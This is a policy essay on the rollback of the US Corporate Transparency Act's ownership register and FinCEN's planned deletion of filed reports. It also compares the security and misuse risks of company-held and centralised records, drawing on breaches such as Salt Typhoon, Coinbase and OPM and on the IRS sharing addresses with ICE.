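Suppose police learn that a Delaware company called Harbour Nine owns a flat in Miami, and suspect that a drug trafficker paid for it. The state's file names an agent who accepts legal papers for the company, but the agent may have dealt only with a lawyer. If Harbour Nine has an American bank account, the bank should know who owns the company. Federal agents can look for the account with a section 314(a) request, then subpoena the bank's file. But if the money for the flat came from an account abroad, there may be no American bank to ask.

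In 2022 the Treasury identified the lack of timely access to ownership information as a key weakness in the country's defences against money laundering, according to FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025), the interim rule that later exempted American companies. The 2016 rule also did not cover the point at which someone creates a company, which can reveal its original owners.

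### What companies had to file

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act on 1 January 2021 as part of a defence bill, overriding President Trump's veto. FinCEN's reporting rule took effect three years later. It covered corporations, limited liability companies and similar entities formed in the United States, as well as foreign companies that registered to do business there. It exempted 23 types of entity, including large operating companies and firms that regulators already supervised, so the duty to report fell mainly on small businesses.

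A company had to report its name, address and tax number. For each beneficial owner, it had to give a name, date of birth and address, with a copy of a document such as a passport or driving licence. A beneficial owner was anyone who exercised substantial control over the company or held at least 25% of it. Companies formed from 2024 onwards also had to name up to two people who had handled the registration. Older companies had until 1 January 2025 to file, and every company had to report later changes within 30 days.

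The public could not search the register. FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Access and Safeguards* (2023) set different conditions for each kind of user. Federal agencies could search it for national security, intelligence or law enforcement work without a court's authorisation, but state and local police needed one. A bank could see a customer's entry only if the customer agreed.

In the Miami case, a federal agent could have searched for "Harbour Nine" and found the owner's name within minutes. She couldn't have been sure the name was right, because FinCEN did not check what companies submitted. A trafficker could have named a cousin, though doing so would have been a crime, which might at least have given prosecutors something to charge.

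### The constitutional challenges

FinCEN expected about 32 million companies to file. It received 15 million domestic reports, which is just under half that number even if each came from a different company. Court orders explain some of the shortfall, because the first nationwide order came four weeks before the deadline for older companies.

| Date | What happened | Did American companies have to file? |
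|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2024 | The reporting rule took effect | Yes |
| 3 December 2024 | A federal judge in Texas blocked the Act nationwide | No |
| 7 January 2025 | A second Texas judge suspended the reporting rule | No |
| 23 January 2025 | The Supreme Court lifted the first order during the appeal | No, because the second order still applied |
| 18 February 2025 | The second judge lifted his own order | Yes, most of them by 21 March |
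| 2 March 2025 | The Treasury said it would not enforce the duty against them | Only on paper |
| 26 March 2025 | The interim rule exempted them | No |
| 14 August 2026 | The final rule made the exemption permanent | No |

The challengers argued that Congress had no power to regulate the mere act of forming a company, which is a matter for the states. They also argued that demanding every owner's details without suspicion of wrongdoing violated the Fourth Amendment. According to the *Amicus Brief in Texas Top Cop Shop v Blanche* (2026) from The Buckeye Institute, an Ohio think tank, the Act made every incorporation grounds for the government to collect sensitive personal information in bulk.

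In December 2025 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected both arguments and reversed an Alabama judge's ruling for a small-business group. According to Law360's *National Small Business United, et al v. U.S. Department of the Treasury*, the court reasoned that the Act regulates economic activity that substantially affects trade between states and does not breach the ban on unreasonable searches. The court ruled only on the Act as written, so an owner could still object to how the government applied it to him. Even so, the ruling partly answers the question about routine reports that the Supreme Court left open in *Shultz*.

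By then the government was defending a law that it had mostly stopped applying. MLex's *New rule may render Corporate Transparency Act case moot* reports that the government asked the Supreme Court not to take the case because the new rule might leave nothing to decide. Law360's *Corp. Transparency Law Unconstitutional, Justices Told* reports that the small-business group wanted a ruling to stop a future administration from reviving the reporting duty. West Virginia and 24 other states supported the group. On 5 October 2026 the justices declined to hear the group's case and a similar one from Texas.

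### How the Treasury exempted almost everyone

The Act lets the Treasury Secretary exempt a class of companies if he finds that their reports would not serve the public interest and would not be "highly useful" against crimes such as money laundering and serious tax fraud. The Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security must agree in writing. In March 2025 Secretary Bessent made that finding about every company formed in the United States. He also excused foreign companies from naming their American owners.

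His main reason was that most small businesses are honest and the reports were a burden on them. FinCEN had estimated the cost at $21.7 billion in the first year. He accepted that the exemption could help some criminals but thought the banks' duty to identify owners would reduce that risk.

The evidence for the finding is thin. FinCEN acknowledged that it had not yet done the analysis needed to estimate the value of the lost reports, and that its earlier estimates had also been partly speculative. American companies had been required to report for just over a year, so investigators had little time to build a record of cases the reports had helped solve.

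FinCEN also argued that foreign companies were riskier, citing a 2018 international study in which most of the cases with shell companies (companies with no real business of their own) included a company in a foreign jurisdiction. But "foreign" there presumably means foreign to the country where the case arose, so a Delaware company could count as foreign.

Of the 118 comment letters FinCEN received, 40 supported the exemptions, 28 opposed them and 50 were neutral (Aschettino, *FinCEN Permanently Frees U.S. Companies and Persons From CTA Beneficial Ownership Reporting*). Some commenters warned that a foreigner could avoid reporting by forming an American company instead of registering a foreign one. FinCEN did not close this gap and relied on the banks' duty and existing investigative powers (Haynes Boone, *FinCEN Finalizes Rule Limiting Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements to Foreign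 Filers*, 2026).

About 28,000 foreign companies must still report, fewer than one in 1,000 of those the original rule covered. Aschettino notes that only about 13,000 of them had filed by the end of 2025. The register was therefore less than half complete even for the companies the Treasury considers most dangerous.

### Objections from investigators and abroad

Police and prosecutors were among the main opponents of the exemption. FACT Coalition's *Criminals Get Free Pass in Treasury’s Rule Rolling Back Protections*, a statement from an alliance of anti-corruption groups, quotes the head of the National District Attorneys Association as saying that the exemption had significantly hindered prosecutors investigating American shell companies used by cartels, human traffickers and online fraudsters. Narcotics officers' associations had opposed the interim rule. GAO concluded that the exemption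 was so broad that the government needed a plan to deal with the abuse of domestic shell companies.

On 1 December 2026 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, published its evaluation of the United States. *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026) reports that FATF rated the effectiveness of American measures on company ownership as low, the same as in 2016. FATF found that the United States had not shown that the narrower register matched the risks, and it asked the government to end the exemption for American owners. The country has three years to act on the recommendations and must report on its progress, but FATF did not put it on the "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring.

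The evaluation also partly supports the Treasury. FATF gave the United States one of its two highest ratings on nine of 11 measures of effectiveness. It found that American authorities can identify beneficial owners in complex investigations, but that scattered information and slow access make this hard to do systematically. A determined team with subpoenas can usually find out who owns Harbour Nine, but without a register it is much harder to discover that the same man also owns 30 other companies.

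Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October 2026 to overturn the exemption. They argue that exempting more than 99.9% of the companies covered by the Act amounts to repealing it, according to The Dispute Index's *21 states sue over Treasury rule ending U.S. company ownership reports* (2026). The argument is strong because Congress is unlikely to have created a national register and meant the Treasury to empty it. But the Act sets no limit on the size of an exempt class, and the case may depend more on whether the Treasury properly justified its finding. The states also allege that Bessent failed to consult the other two departments properly.

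### Has FinCEN deleted the records?

When FinCEN issued the final rule, it promised to remove the American data that companies had already filed. Many commenters had asked for this, and FinCEN agreed, citing privacy, information security and public trust. According to Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, FinCEN plans to search the database once and delete the reports of American companies, along with the details of anyone it reasonably believes to be a US person, for example because they supplied an American passport or driving licence. It does not expect to delete American data in reports filed after 10 February 2027.

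The method could remove some information that the law still requires. A foreign student can hold a Texas driving licence, so if he owns a foreign company that does business in the United States, FinCEN might mistake him for an American and delete his details.

Like any federal agency, FinCEN needs the approval of the Archivist of the United States, who heads the National Archives, before it can lawfully destroy records. The Archivist considers public comments, the agency's need for the records, people's legal rights and the records' historical value, according to PolicyRisk's *What Gets Shredded?*. The Archives published FinCEN's request in October 2026 and took comments until 30 November. On the last day, a bipartisan group of 19 attorneys general objected to the destruction, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Trump Administration’s Proposed Destruction*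 (2026).

Pycraft found no public decision from the Archives by 1 December. The states that sued in October argue that the deletion would break the law on keeping federal records, and they have asked the court to stop it while the case continues. The law firm Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* says it is unclear whether FinCEN has already started deleting the data. FinCEN has promised to announce on its website when it has finished, but it won't confirm to individual companies or owners that their data has been deleted.

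FinCEN had already limited federal agencies' access to the register by June 2026, according to *FinCEN reduced access to beneficial ownership information* (Cohn, 2026). Investigators have therefore lost some use of the records.

### What investigators have left

Investigators again depend mainly on banks, which now have to check who owns a company less often. Since February 2026, a bank has had to identify a company's owners only when the company opens its first account, when the bank learns something that casts doubt on its records, or when its own risk procedures call for a check, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*. If a trafficker buys Harbour Nine two years after it opened its account, the bank may go on listing the previous owner until it has a reason to check.

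It is reasonable for banks to stop asking the same customer the same questions for every new account, since the repetition wastes time. But the Treasury justified closing most of the register partly by citing the banks' records, and then allowed banks to update those records less often. The Act requires FinCEN to revise the bank rule further.

### Can a central register last, and can its data be withdrawn?

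A new administration used the Act's exemption clause to exempt almost all companies from the register, without a vote in Congress or a final court ruling against the Act. Opponents had tried both of those routes too. As the small-business group took its case to the Supreme Court, a House committee was preparing to consider a bill to repeal the Act, according to Leddy, in *Group Urges Supreme Court to Hear Corporate Transparency Act Case*. A later administration could use the same Act to bring the reporting duty back.

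The register seems to have been vulnerable because of who had to file. Central storage was probably not the cause, since FinCEN's database of bank reports has lasted for decades. Most of those reports come from several thousand financial firms with compliance staff. The register applied to about 32 million businesses, many of them too small to employ an accountant, and most of their owners had never done anything that would interest an investigator. Politicians have a good reason to promise relief from a duty that falls on so many voters.

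Deleting the reports would make the reversal harder to undo. If the states win after FinCEN has erased them, every company will have to file again. Even without updates, the old reports would be useful if FinCEN kept them, because they show who owned a company in 2024 and investigators often look into crimes years later. No single decision can destroy so much when companies hold the records. If a president abolished the banks' duty, the existing files would remain in thousands of banks, at least until each bank chose to discard them.

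FinCEN's promise is less reassuring for the people in the register, because it covers only FinCEN's own system. An agency that copied a report into a case file before the deletion may keep it, and owners will not be able to check whether FinCEN has deleted their details. Federal records law also makes deletion harder, because it is meant to stop officials from destroying evidence and makes no exception for information that the government has decided it should not have. Secure Flight avoids much of this difficulty because its deletion rule applied from the start. FinCEN promised deletion only after it had 15 million reports, when investigators and 21 attorneys general already had reasons to want them kept.

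## Are records safer from theft with companies or with the government?

FinCEN promised to delete American companies' ownership reports partly for information security, since deleted records can't be stolen. Hackers, bribed workers and leakers have taken government-required records from both companies and agencies. The known breaches can't show which of the two protects records better on average, because nobody knows how many thefts go unnoticed, but they are better evidence of how much a thief can get from each.

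### Salt Typhoon

Chinese hackers had access to America's largest telephone and internet companies for years before American officials discovered it in 2024. China's Ministry of State Security backs the group, known as Salt Typhoon, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FCC votes to reverse telecom security rulemaking issued under Biden*. In December 2024 the White House said that the hackers had breached at least nine American carriers. The Record's *FCC spikes Biden-era cyber regulations prompted by Salt Typhoon telecom breaches* (2025) names Verizon, AT&T and Lumen, and SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) adds Viasat, Charter and Windstream. The FBI later concluded that the campaign had affected more than 80 countries, and about 600 organisations received warnings that the hackers might have reached them.

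The hackers obtained call detail records, which in this case also showed where a person was during each call. They also got into lawful-intercept systems, the equipment that the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994 requires carriers to maintain so that they can carry out wiretap orders. Normally, an investigator with a court's authorisation sends a request through the carrier's secure website. Once a carrier employee approves it, the FBI receives the records or, with a special order, listens to calls live.

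Through these systems the hackers targeted the calls of Donald Trump and JD Vance during the 2024 presidential campaign, along with communications tied to Kamala Harris. In some cases they captured audio and text messages. They reportedly concentrated on about 150 prominent people but could reach far more. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Experts Agree U.S. Communications Networks Remain Vulnerable Following Salt Typhoon Hack*, Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said the operation could track the locations of millions of Americans.

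Leaving call records with the carriers didn't stop a foreign intelligence service from getting them. Some of the damage also came through equipment that the government required carriers to install to give it access.

T-Mobile largely escaped because it found the intruders early. After months of searching for suspicious activity, its head of security and three colleagues cut the cable of a compromised system at a data centre near Seattle. If all the carriers' records had been in one central database, T-Mobile's vigilance would not have protected anyone's records.

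Other carriers had neglected basic maintenance. Cantwell said investigators had found equipment with known faults that the carriers could have repaired seven years earlier. A June 2022 report also warned the government of "major structural vulnerabilities" in American telephone networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks, commissioned the report and then withheld it for four years, according to *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026). Senator Ron Wyden argues that publishing it earlier would have given Congress time to set mandatory standards and prevent the breach. That is uncertain, because former officials told Bloomberg that the hackers had used one of the reported weaknesses for early reconnaissance but not to enter American networks.

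### A security ruling that lasted ten months

On 15 January 2025, five days before the change of administration, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates carriers, ruled with immediate effect that CALEA already required them to secure their networks against all unauthorised interception. The FCC warned carriers that they were unlikely to meet this duty without basic precautions such as using strong passwords and fixing known weaknesses. A companion proposal would have required carriers, broadcasters and other communications firms to write security plans and confirm every year that they had done so.

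Three industry associations asked the FCC to withdraw the ruling. On 20 November 2025, under a new chairman, Brendan Carr, the FCC voted two to one to do so and also dropped the companion proposal. *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (FCC, 2025) gives the majority's three reasons. First, CALEA's security clause covers interception within a carrier's "switching premises", where it routes calls, but the ruling applied to the whole network. Second, courts have read "interception" to mean capturing a message in transit, which excludes stored data. Third, the FCC could enforce CALEA only by making rules, after giving the public a chance to comment. FinCEN's $200 cash order met much the same objection in San Diego.

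The majority also thought the ruling wouldn't improve security. It imposed the same vague duty on every carrier, whatever its size, without identifying which weaknesses to fix first. Carriers had meanwhile agreed to repair equipment faster, tighten access to their systems and share more information about threats. The head of the FCC's cybersecurity division called the rules redundant for this reason, according to Axios' *FCC rolls back telecom cybersecurity rules*.

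Anna Gomez, the commissioner who dissented, replied that "handshake agreements without teeth" would not stop state-sponsored hackers. She complained that the FCC had set no milestones for the public to judge whether its approach was working. Senator Mark Warner said that few, if any, of the steps Carr cited would have prevented Salt Typhoon. Cantwell asked AT&T and Verizon in June 2025 for documents proving that they had fixed their networks, but neither had supplied any by December. The FCC concedes in its order that hackers are still exploiting some of the weaknesses.

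The majority's legal argument seems fairly strong, particularly on stored data. But if it is right, CALEA requires carriers to build wiretap systems without requiring them to protect the stored call records that Salt Typhoon took. That is a good reason to write a proper rule. The FCC could have answered its own objection about procedure by narrowing the companion proposal and inviting comments on it. Instead it is relying mainly on voluntary commitments, much as TD Bank's regulator relied for years on promises of better monitoring.

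The FCC also points to its separate action against companies with ties to the Chinese state, but that work is incomplete. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a House investigation found three Chinese state-owned carriers had kept equipment and data centre space in the United States.

### Coinbase's identity files

Know-your-customer rules require financial firms to verify their customers' identities, which creates files that criminals want. In May 2025 Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange that had fought the IRS over customer records, disclosed that criminals had bribed some of its customer-support workers outside the United States to copy customers' data.

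The theft affected 69,461 people, fewer than 1% of the exchange's monthly customers. The thieves got names, home addresses, account balances, the last four digits of Social Security numbers, and images of passports and driving licences, but no passwords. They demanded $20 million to keep the theft quiet. Coinbase refused and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to their arrest and conviction. It estimated the theft would cost it $180 million to $400 million, including repayments to customers whom the criminals had tricked into sending them money.

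A stolen home address is harder to change than a stolen password, and a criminal who knows both a customer's address and her balance may come to her home. A central database would have added another place to steal the files from. The exchange would still have held its own copy, because it has to check a new customer's identity before it opens an account. In the earlier dispute, a judge had refused to give the IRS the files from Coinbase's identity checks, so there was one fewer copy to steal.

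### Thefts from government agencies

In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which ran background checks on most federal employees, discovered that hackers had copied the files of 21.5 million people. Most had applied for a check, and the rest were mainly applicants' spouses and partners. Applicants had to list relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and some psychiatric treatment. The hackers also took 5.6 million people's fingerprints. American officials suspected China. Applicants had given this information to the government themselves, so the case is little help in deciding whether to collect records from companies. But it shows how much can be stolen from one central store, since it had about 310 times as many victims as the Coinbase theft.

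An insider leaked records from FinCEN. In September 2020, BuzzFeed News and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published articles based on more than 2,100 leaked suspicious activity reports, which described over $2 trillion in transactions. Natalie Mayflower Edwards, a senior FinCEN official, had already pleaded guilty to conspiring to disclose such reports to a journalist and was later sentenced to six months in prison.

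The articles described how large banks had kept moving money for customers they had reported, and the public had a strong interest in knowing that. But the reports also named people whom no court had convicted of anything and who had had no chance to answer the banks' suspicions. The leaked reports were a tiny share of FinCEN's database, yet they came from many banks, whereas an employee of one bank could have leaked only that bank's reports.

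On 17 February 2026 the FBI noticed unusual activity on a network it uses to manage surveillance. Though unclassified, the network held personal details of people under investigation and the results of pen registers, which log the numbers a phone connects with, according to Security Boulevard's *FBI is Investigating the ‘Sophisticated’ Hack of Its Surveillance System*. The hackers got in through a third party and exposed the phone numbers of people the FBI was monitoring, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026). On 23 March Justice Department officials classed the breach as a "major incident" under federal security law, according to Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported a suspected link to China.

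Other agencies have had similar problems since. In August, hackers breached a Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives computer that held information about the targets of investigations (Greig, 2026, *DOJ firearms agency says hackers breached system containing investigation targets*). The bureau had not connected that computer to its other systems, which limited the damage.

In November the FBI began investigating an apparent hack of its National Crime Information Center, according to ABC News' *FBI investigating apparent hack of a key criminal justice information database* (2026). Police across the country use this central database during traffic stops, and it includes records on fugitives, missing children and suspected terrorists. The extent of the breach is still unclear, and hackers who enter such a system don't necessarily copy all of it, as Sabin notes in *Latest hack of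 FBI puts personal records at risk* (2026). On 4 December the New York Times reported that officials suspected hackers tied to China of using AI tools to breach several agencies' networks, including some used by the CIA and FBI, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026).

This history offers little evidence that records become safer when the government takes them over. Earlier in 2026, GAO found that 13 of 24 major federal agencies had reported serious weaknesses in their controls over information systems, according to Sabin.

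### Ten holders or one

Even if companies and agencies were equally good at security, the number of holders would matter. Suppose ten companies each hold one million records, and each has a 5% chance per year of having all its records stolen. The expected loss is 10 × 5% × 1 million, or 500,000 records a year. If one central database holds all ten million records with the same 5% risk, the expected loss is 5% × 10 million, which is also 500,000 records a year.

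The pattern of losses is very different, though. If the companies' risks are independent, the chance that all ten avoid a breach for a year is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. That leaves about a 40% chance of at least one breach, compared with 5% for the central database. But any breach of the central database takes all ten million records. The companies would lose that many only if all ten were breached in the same year, which has a chance of about one in 10 trillion under the same assumption.

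Which pattern is worse depends on the records. If each stolen passport image does about the same harm, the two patterns are equally bad over time. But a complete set of call records is probably worth more to a spy than ten tenths stolen separately, because it reveals contacts between customers of different carriers. Separate holders are better for such records. A single holder is better if even a small theft would be a disaster.

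The 5% figure is an illustration, and the risks may differ. The government could concentrate its best security staff on one database. If that reduced the yearly risk to 2%, the expected loss would fall to 200,000 records. But a database with everyone's records is a more valuable target, so a foreign intelligence service would have reason to spend more to break into it.

### When one campaign reaches many companies

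The figure of one in 10 trillion is far too low, because breaches at different companies are not independent. Salt Typhoon got into at least nine American carriers in a single campaign. Companies in the same industry often use similar equipment and software, and a foreign government that wants one carrier's records probably wants the others' too.

Suppose each company's total risk is still 5%, but now includes a 2% chance of a campaign that breaches all ten at once. Separate breaches make up the remaining risk of roughly 3% per company. The expected loss is still 500,000 records. The chance of at least one breach falls from 40% to about 28%, because more of the breaches happen together. The chance of losing everything rises to about one in 50, much closer to the central database's one in 20. If the companies shared all their risk, they would be just as likely as the central database to lose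 everything.

Actual campaigns usually fall in between, since a company such as T-Mobile may stop the intruders in time. Government agencies also share risks. In August 2026 the FBI reported that one Chinese group had targeted NASA, the Justice Department and several other agencies, according to ABC News' *FBI says Chinese hacking group targeted government agencies, hospitals and military* (2026). Dividing a central database among several agencies would therefore give less protection than the simple calculation implies.

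### Copies on both sides

Companies usually still need their own copies of records once the government has them, although the calculation so far has assumed that they delete them. The practical choice is therefore usually between company-held records alone and company-held records plus a central database.

If a company and the government both hold a record, and each has an independent 5% chance of a breach in a given year, the chance that neither copy is stolen that year is 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%. The chance of theft is therefore 9.75%, almost double the 5% chance with one copy.

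| Who holds the ten million records | Expected number stolen in a year | Chance of at least one breach | Chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten companies with independent risks | 500,000 | 40% | About 1 in 10 trillion |
| Ten companies with a 2% risk of a shared campaign | 500,000 | 28% | About 1 in 50 |
| One central database | 500,000 | 5% | 1 in 20 |
| Ten companies with independent risks, plus a central database | 975,000 | 43% | 1 in 20 |

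A narrow trigger reduces the extra exposure. If the government received only one record in ten, the expected number stolen would be about 548,000 instead of 975,000. Deleting records quickly also reduces exposure. If records arrive at a steady rate, a database that keeps them for seven days holds less than 0.4% as many as one that keeps them for five years.

Even when companies hold the records, the government still ends up with some copies, because agencies store the records they request in their own files. The pen-register results on the FBI's network, for example, were data about people's phone calls that the bureau had collected under particular legal orders. A request-based system creates far fewer government copies than routine reporting does, but those copies concern the people who interest investigators most.

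### Lists of people under surveillance

A carrier's customer file might contain 100 million phone numbers, and a foreign intelligence service couldn't tell from it which ones the FBI was monitoring. A list of a few thousand numbers under surveillance would reveal them. John Fokker, a former Dutch police official, told Nextgov/FCW that a foreign service could use such data to learn which contacts to cut off and which agents to bring home. If the list is complete, a spy whose number isn't on it can also carry on more confidently.

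The Office of Personnel Management breach also created a risk for intelligence officers whose records were not stolen. The CIA kept its own personnel files, so a supposed diplomat who did not appear in the stolen records might be identified as an intelligence officer. The agency reportedly withdrew several officers from the American embassy in Beijing as a precaution.

Lists of this kind exist under either arrangement. Carriers' lawful-intercept systems handle wiretap requests, and banks keep copies of their suspicious activity reports and receive suspects' names under section 314(a). An agency that searches a central database also creates a list, in the form of a search log of everyone it has looked for. The agency can't simply delete the log, because inspectors need it to detect improper searches.

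Even a small theft from a list of the people a government is searching for can ruin an investigation or endanger an informant, so such a list is safer with very few holders. Bulk records about ordinary customers are safer with many holders, because the worst outcome is losing all the records at once. Governments therefore have a reason to leave bulk records with companies while revealing as little as possible about their searches. Germany comes close to this by retrieving account data from banks automatically, but a bank that doesn't know about a search can't object if it is improper.

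## Which arrangement makes government misuse harder?

Officials who are allowed to see records can misuse them too. A police officer might look up his ex-wife's finances, or an administration might have staff search for people who gave money to its opponents. A government can also collect records for one purpose and later use them for another. Someone could prevent or discover such misuse at four points.

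| When | Company-held records | Central database |
|---|---|---|
| Before a search | The official must send a demand, and sometimes needs a judge's approval | The agency usually applies its own rules, though a law can require a judge's approval |
| During it | The company decides what the demand covers | Software can ask for a case number or limit the results |
| Afterwards | Both the company and the agency may have a record of the demand | The agency has a log of the search |
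| When the government wants a new use | The agency must send a new demand | The agency can change its rules, unless a law forbids the new use |

The company's advantage in the last row applies only to records it hasn't yet handed over. Once an agency has a copy, the company can't control what happens to it.

### Do companies resist?

Some companies do contest government demands for data. Coinbase and Google both got officials to accept less data than originally requested, and the Department of Homeland Security dropped its demands in nine of the 15 entries on the EFF's list. But people tend to hear about the cases in which somebody objected.

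Large technology companies also publish transparency reports, which list the number of demands they receive and usually the share in which they handed over at least some data. That share is a poor measure of how much the companies resist. If the police ask for a year of a woman's messages and get only her name, the demand is counted the same way as if the company had sent everything. A demand may also produce no data because the company had no such customer.

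Fighting a demand for records is also expensive. Suppose a company would spend $20,000 in legal fees to fight a subpoena about a customer who brings in $100 a year in profit. It would need 200 years of her business to recover the money. The company might fight anyway to win other customers' trust, but a disclosure ban can stop them from finding out. It is much more likely to fight for a customer who brings in $1 million a year.

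Banks have a further reason to cooperate, because the government supervises them and can fine them for missing suspicious activity. The House Judiciary Committee's *Financial Surveillance in the United States* (2024), a staff report from the committee's Republican majority, followed a whistleblower's disclosure about Bank of America. After the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, the bank had given the FBI, without any legal demand, a list of customers who had used its cards in the Washington area. The report concluded that federal agencies often get financial information from banks without legal process.

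The report was partisan, but lawmakers from both parties have asked GAO to work out how many Americans never learn that the government got their records, according to the office of Rep. Jayapal, a Democrat. They also want GAO to examine "hotwatches", court orders that make a financial firm report a customer's new transactions as they happen. The lawmakers object that agencies get these orders under a broadly worded law of 1789 instead of asking Congress for a specific power. With a hotwatch, the firm still holds the records, but the government sees nearly as much about that one customer as it would in a central database.

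### Who searches FinCEN's database?

A bank doesn't find out when an official reads one of the reports it has filed. An agency that wants to search FinCEN's database must explain its need in writing and sign an agreement. One of the agency's employees then decides which colleagues get accounts. Users must accept the conditions every year and repeat their training every two years. They don't need a judge's approval to search for someone.

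According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), 464 agencies had access to its search tool and made 2.52 million searches with it that year. Some federal agencies made another 61.38 million searches, about 96% of the total, through their own systems. Most of these agencies download the reports in bulk and load them into their own databases, so there are several copies of FinCEN's central database.

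The Treasury inspector general's *Audit of FinCEN's Management of BSA Data* (2026) found that 11 agencies had bulk access in 2019 and had let about 35,000 people use the data. FinCEN's own tool had about 14,000 outside users. In a letter to the FBI's director, the House Judiciary Committee (March 2025) said about 27,000 federal officials had this kind of access and complained that FinCEN couldn't see what they did with it. GAO had made much the same point about cash reports.

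FinCEN had no record of why it began to offer bulk copies. Its policy was to reconsider each agency's need for a bulk copy at least every five years, but the inspector general found no evidence that it had ever done so. One bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, had bulk access for over ten years without signing an agreement. One of FinCEN's internal lists showed 13 agencies with copies, and another showed 14. FinCEN's public notice about the database didn't clearly mention bulk copies, so people whose names were in the reports had little chance to object.

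An earlier audit, Treasury OIG's *Audit of FinCEN's Management of BSA Data* (2024), sampled 104 active accounts and found that every user in the sample who had searched the database had done the training and accepted the conditions. Agencies' agreements also required them to tell FinCEN when they cut off a user for improper searches, but FinCEN had no documents showing that they did. An employee said the rule was hard to enforce. Staff had to search activity logs by hand to find out when an account had been disabled, and the logs mixed people's actions with automatic system actions.

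Much of this evidence dates from 2019 or earlier. FinCEN accepted the recommendations in both audits. It says it has since updated more than 70% of its agreements and now requires a review of bulk access every five years. Neither audit measured how many searches were improper. The inspector general plans to cover FinCEN's monitoring of searches in a final report in the series.

The Treasury also gave six law enforcement agencies access to its register of company owners while it was still developing some of its policies for protecting the data from unauthorised use, according to GAO.

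### German banks that can't see the searches

German banks keep their own files of account holders, but the law requires them to set up their systems so that the bank doesn't learn when BaFin retrieves an entry, which means its employees can't warn a suspect.

A detective could ask BaFin for his ex-wife's accounts using an invented case number. Her bank wouldn't know about the request, and BaFin would have no reason to check it if the case number looked plausible. But BaFin must log each retrieval, including the authority that asked and its case number, and keep the log for at least 18 months. An inspector who compared the log with police files could discover that the case didn't exist. One would expect this kind of check for a central database, although here the banks hold the data.

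A government can also hold records centrally and require a court to approve searches. State and local police needed a court's authorisation to search FinCEN's register of company owners. For about six months in 2009, the NSA needed a court's approval for each search of its phone database. A government can therefore choose where to store records and separately decide who must approve a search.

### Tax records and immigration enforcement

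On 20 March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to remove barriers between federal databases. It required agency heads to give designated officials full access to all unclassified agency records, as far as the law allowed, and to withdraw internal guidance that hindered sharing. The stated aim was to reduce waste and fraud, which is reasonable, since an agency that can't see another's records may pay benefits to someone who has died. But internal guidance is often what keeps records from being used beyond their original purpose.

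A statute makes tax records confidential, and an executive order can't override it. The IRS may give another agency a taxpayer's address for a criminal investigation unrelated to tax, but the agency's request must include the person's name and address. The IRS may disclose the information only to officials who are "personally and directly engaged" in the case. In 2025 the IRS agreed to share data with ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, under this exception.

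ICE then asked for the latest addresses of about 1.28 million people. The IRS supplied 47,289, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026). The IRS matched about 90% of them by name and tax number without comparing the address ICE had given with its own records. Law & Crime quotes a court's finding that the IRS only checked whether ICE had entered "any random five or nine digits" in the address field. In February 2026 the IRS admitted that some of ICE's entries were incomplete or just read "Unknown Address". It estimated that this affected less than 5% of the people whose addresses it had disclosed.

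The government told a judge that a single ICE employee had received all the results. At one case a day, that employee would have needed about 130 years to investigate everyone on the list. The government argued that an officer could be directly engaged in an investigation that begins with a broad look at the data.

The rulings address different questions, although they appear to conflict. In February 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to block the agreement itself, because the statute lets the IRS disclose addresses in response to a proper request. In the second case, *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), a tax advice charity, a small-business association and two unions challenged how the IRS had handled ICE's requests. In November 2025 the judge ordered the IRS to stop sharing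 the data unless it strictly followed the statute, and the D.C. Circuit upheld her order on 8 September 2026.

By then ICE had the addresses. In February 2026 a judge in Massachusetts barred ICE and its parent department from looking at, copying or using them. The government appealed. At a hearing in October, the appeals judges repeatedly suggested that the government's reading of the law could let it target nearly anyone's tax returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*.

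ICE had to request the records from the IRS, which had a legal duty to check each request. This limited the disclosure a little, but the IRS sent fewer than 4% of the addresses probably mainly because it couldn't match the other names, not because it doubted the requests. The IRS and ICE also answer to the same president, who can't replace a bank's chief executive, although a bank may still be timid about refusing requests.

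### Buying records instead of demanding them

Subpoena and warrant requirements limit what an agency can force a company to hand over, but they don't apply when the company is willing to sell. The Stored Communications Act generally stops phone and cloud companies from volunteering customers' records to the government. It doesn't stop them from passing records other than the contents of messages to private buyers, though other laws restrict some of those sales. Data brokers, which collect and resell personal information, can then sell these records to an agency. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to close this gap, but the Senate didn't pass it before that Congress ended.

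When an agency buys records from a company, the company has no reason to object, because the agency is its customer. The people in the records are unlikely to hear about the sale, just as airline passengers did not hear that ARC had sold their ticket records. This is a weakness of company-held records. A law that makes firms keep data they would otherwise delete gives them more to sell, unless it forbids them to use the data for anything else.

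### Who oversees the agencies?

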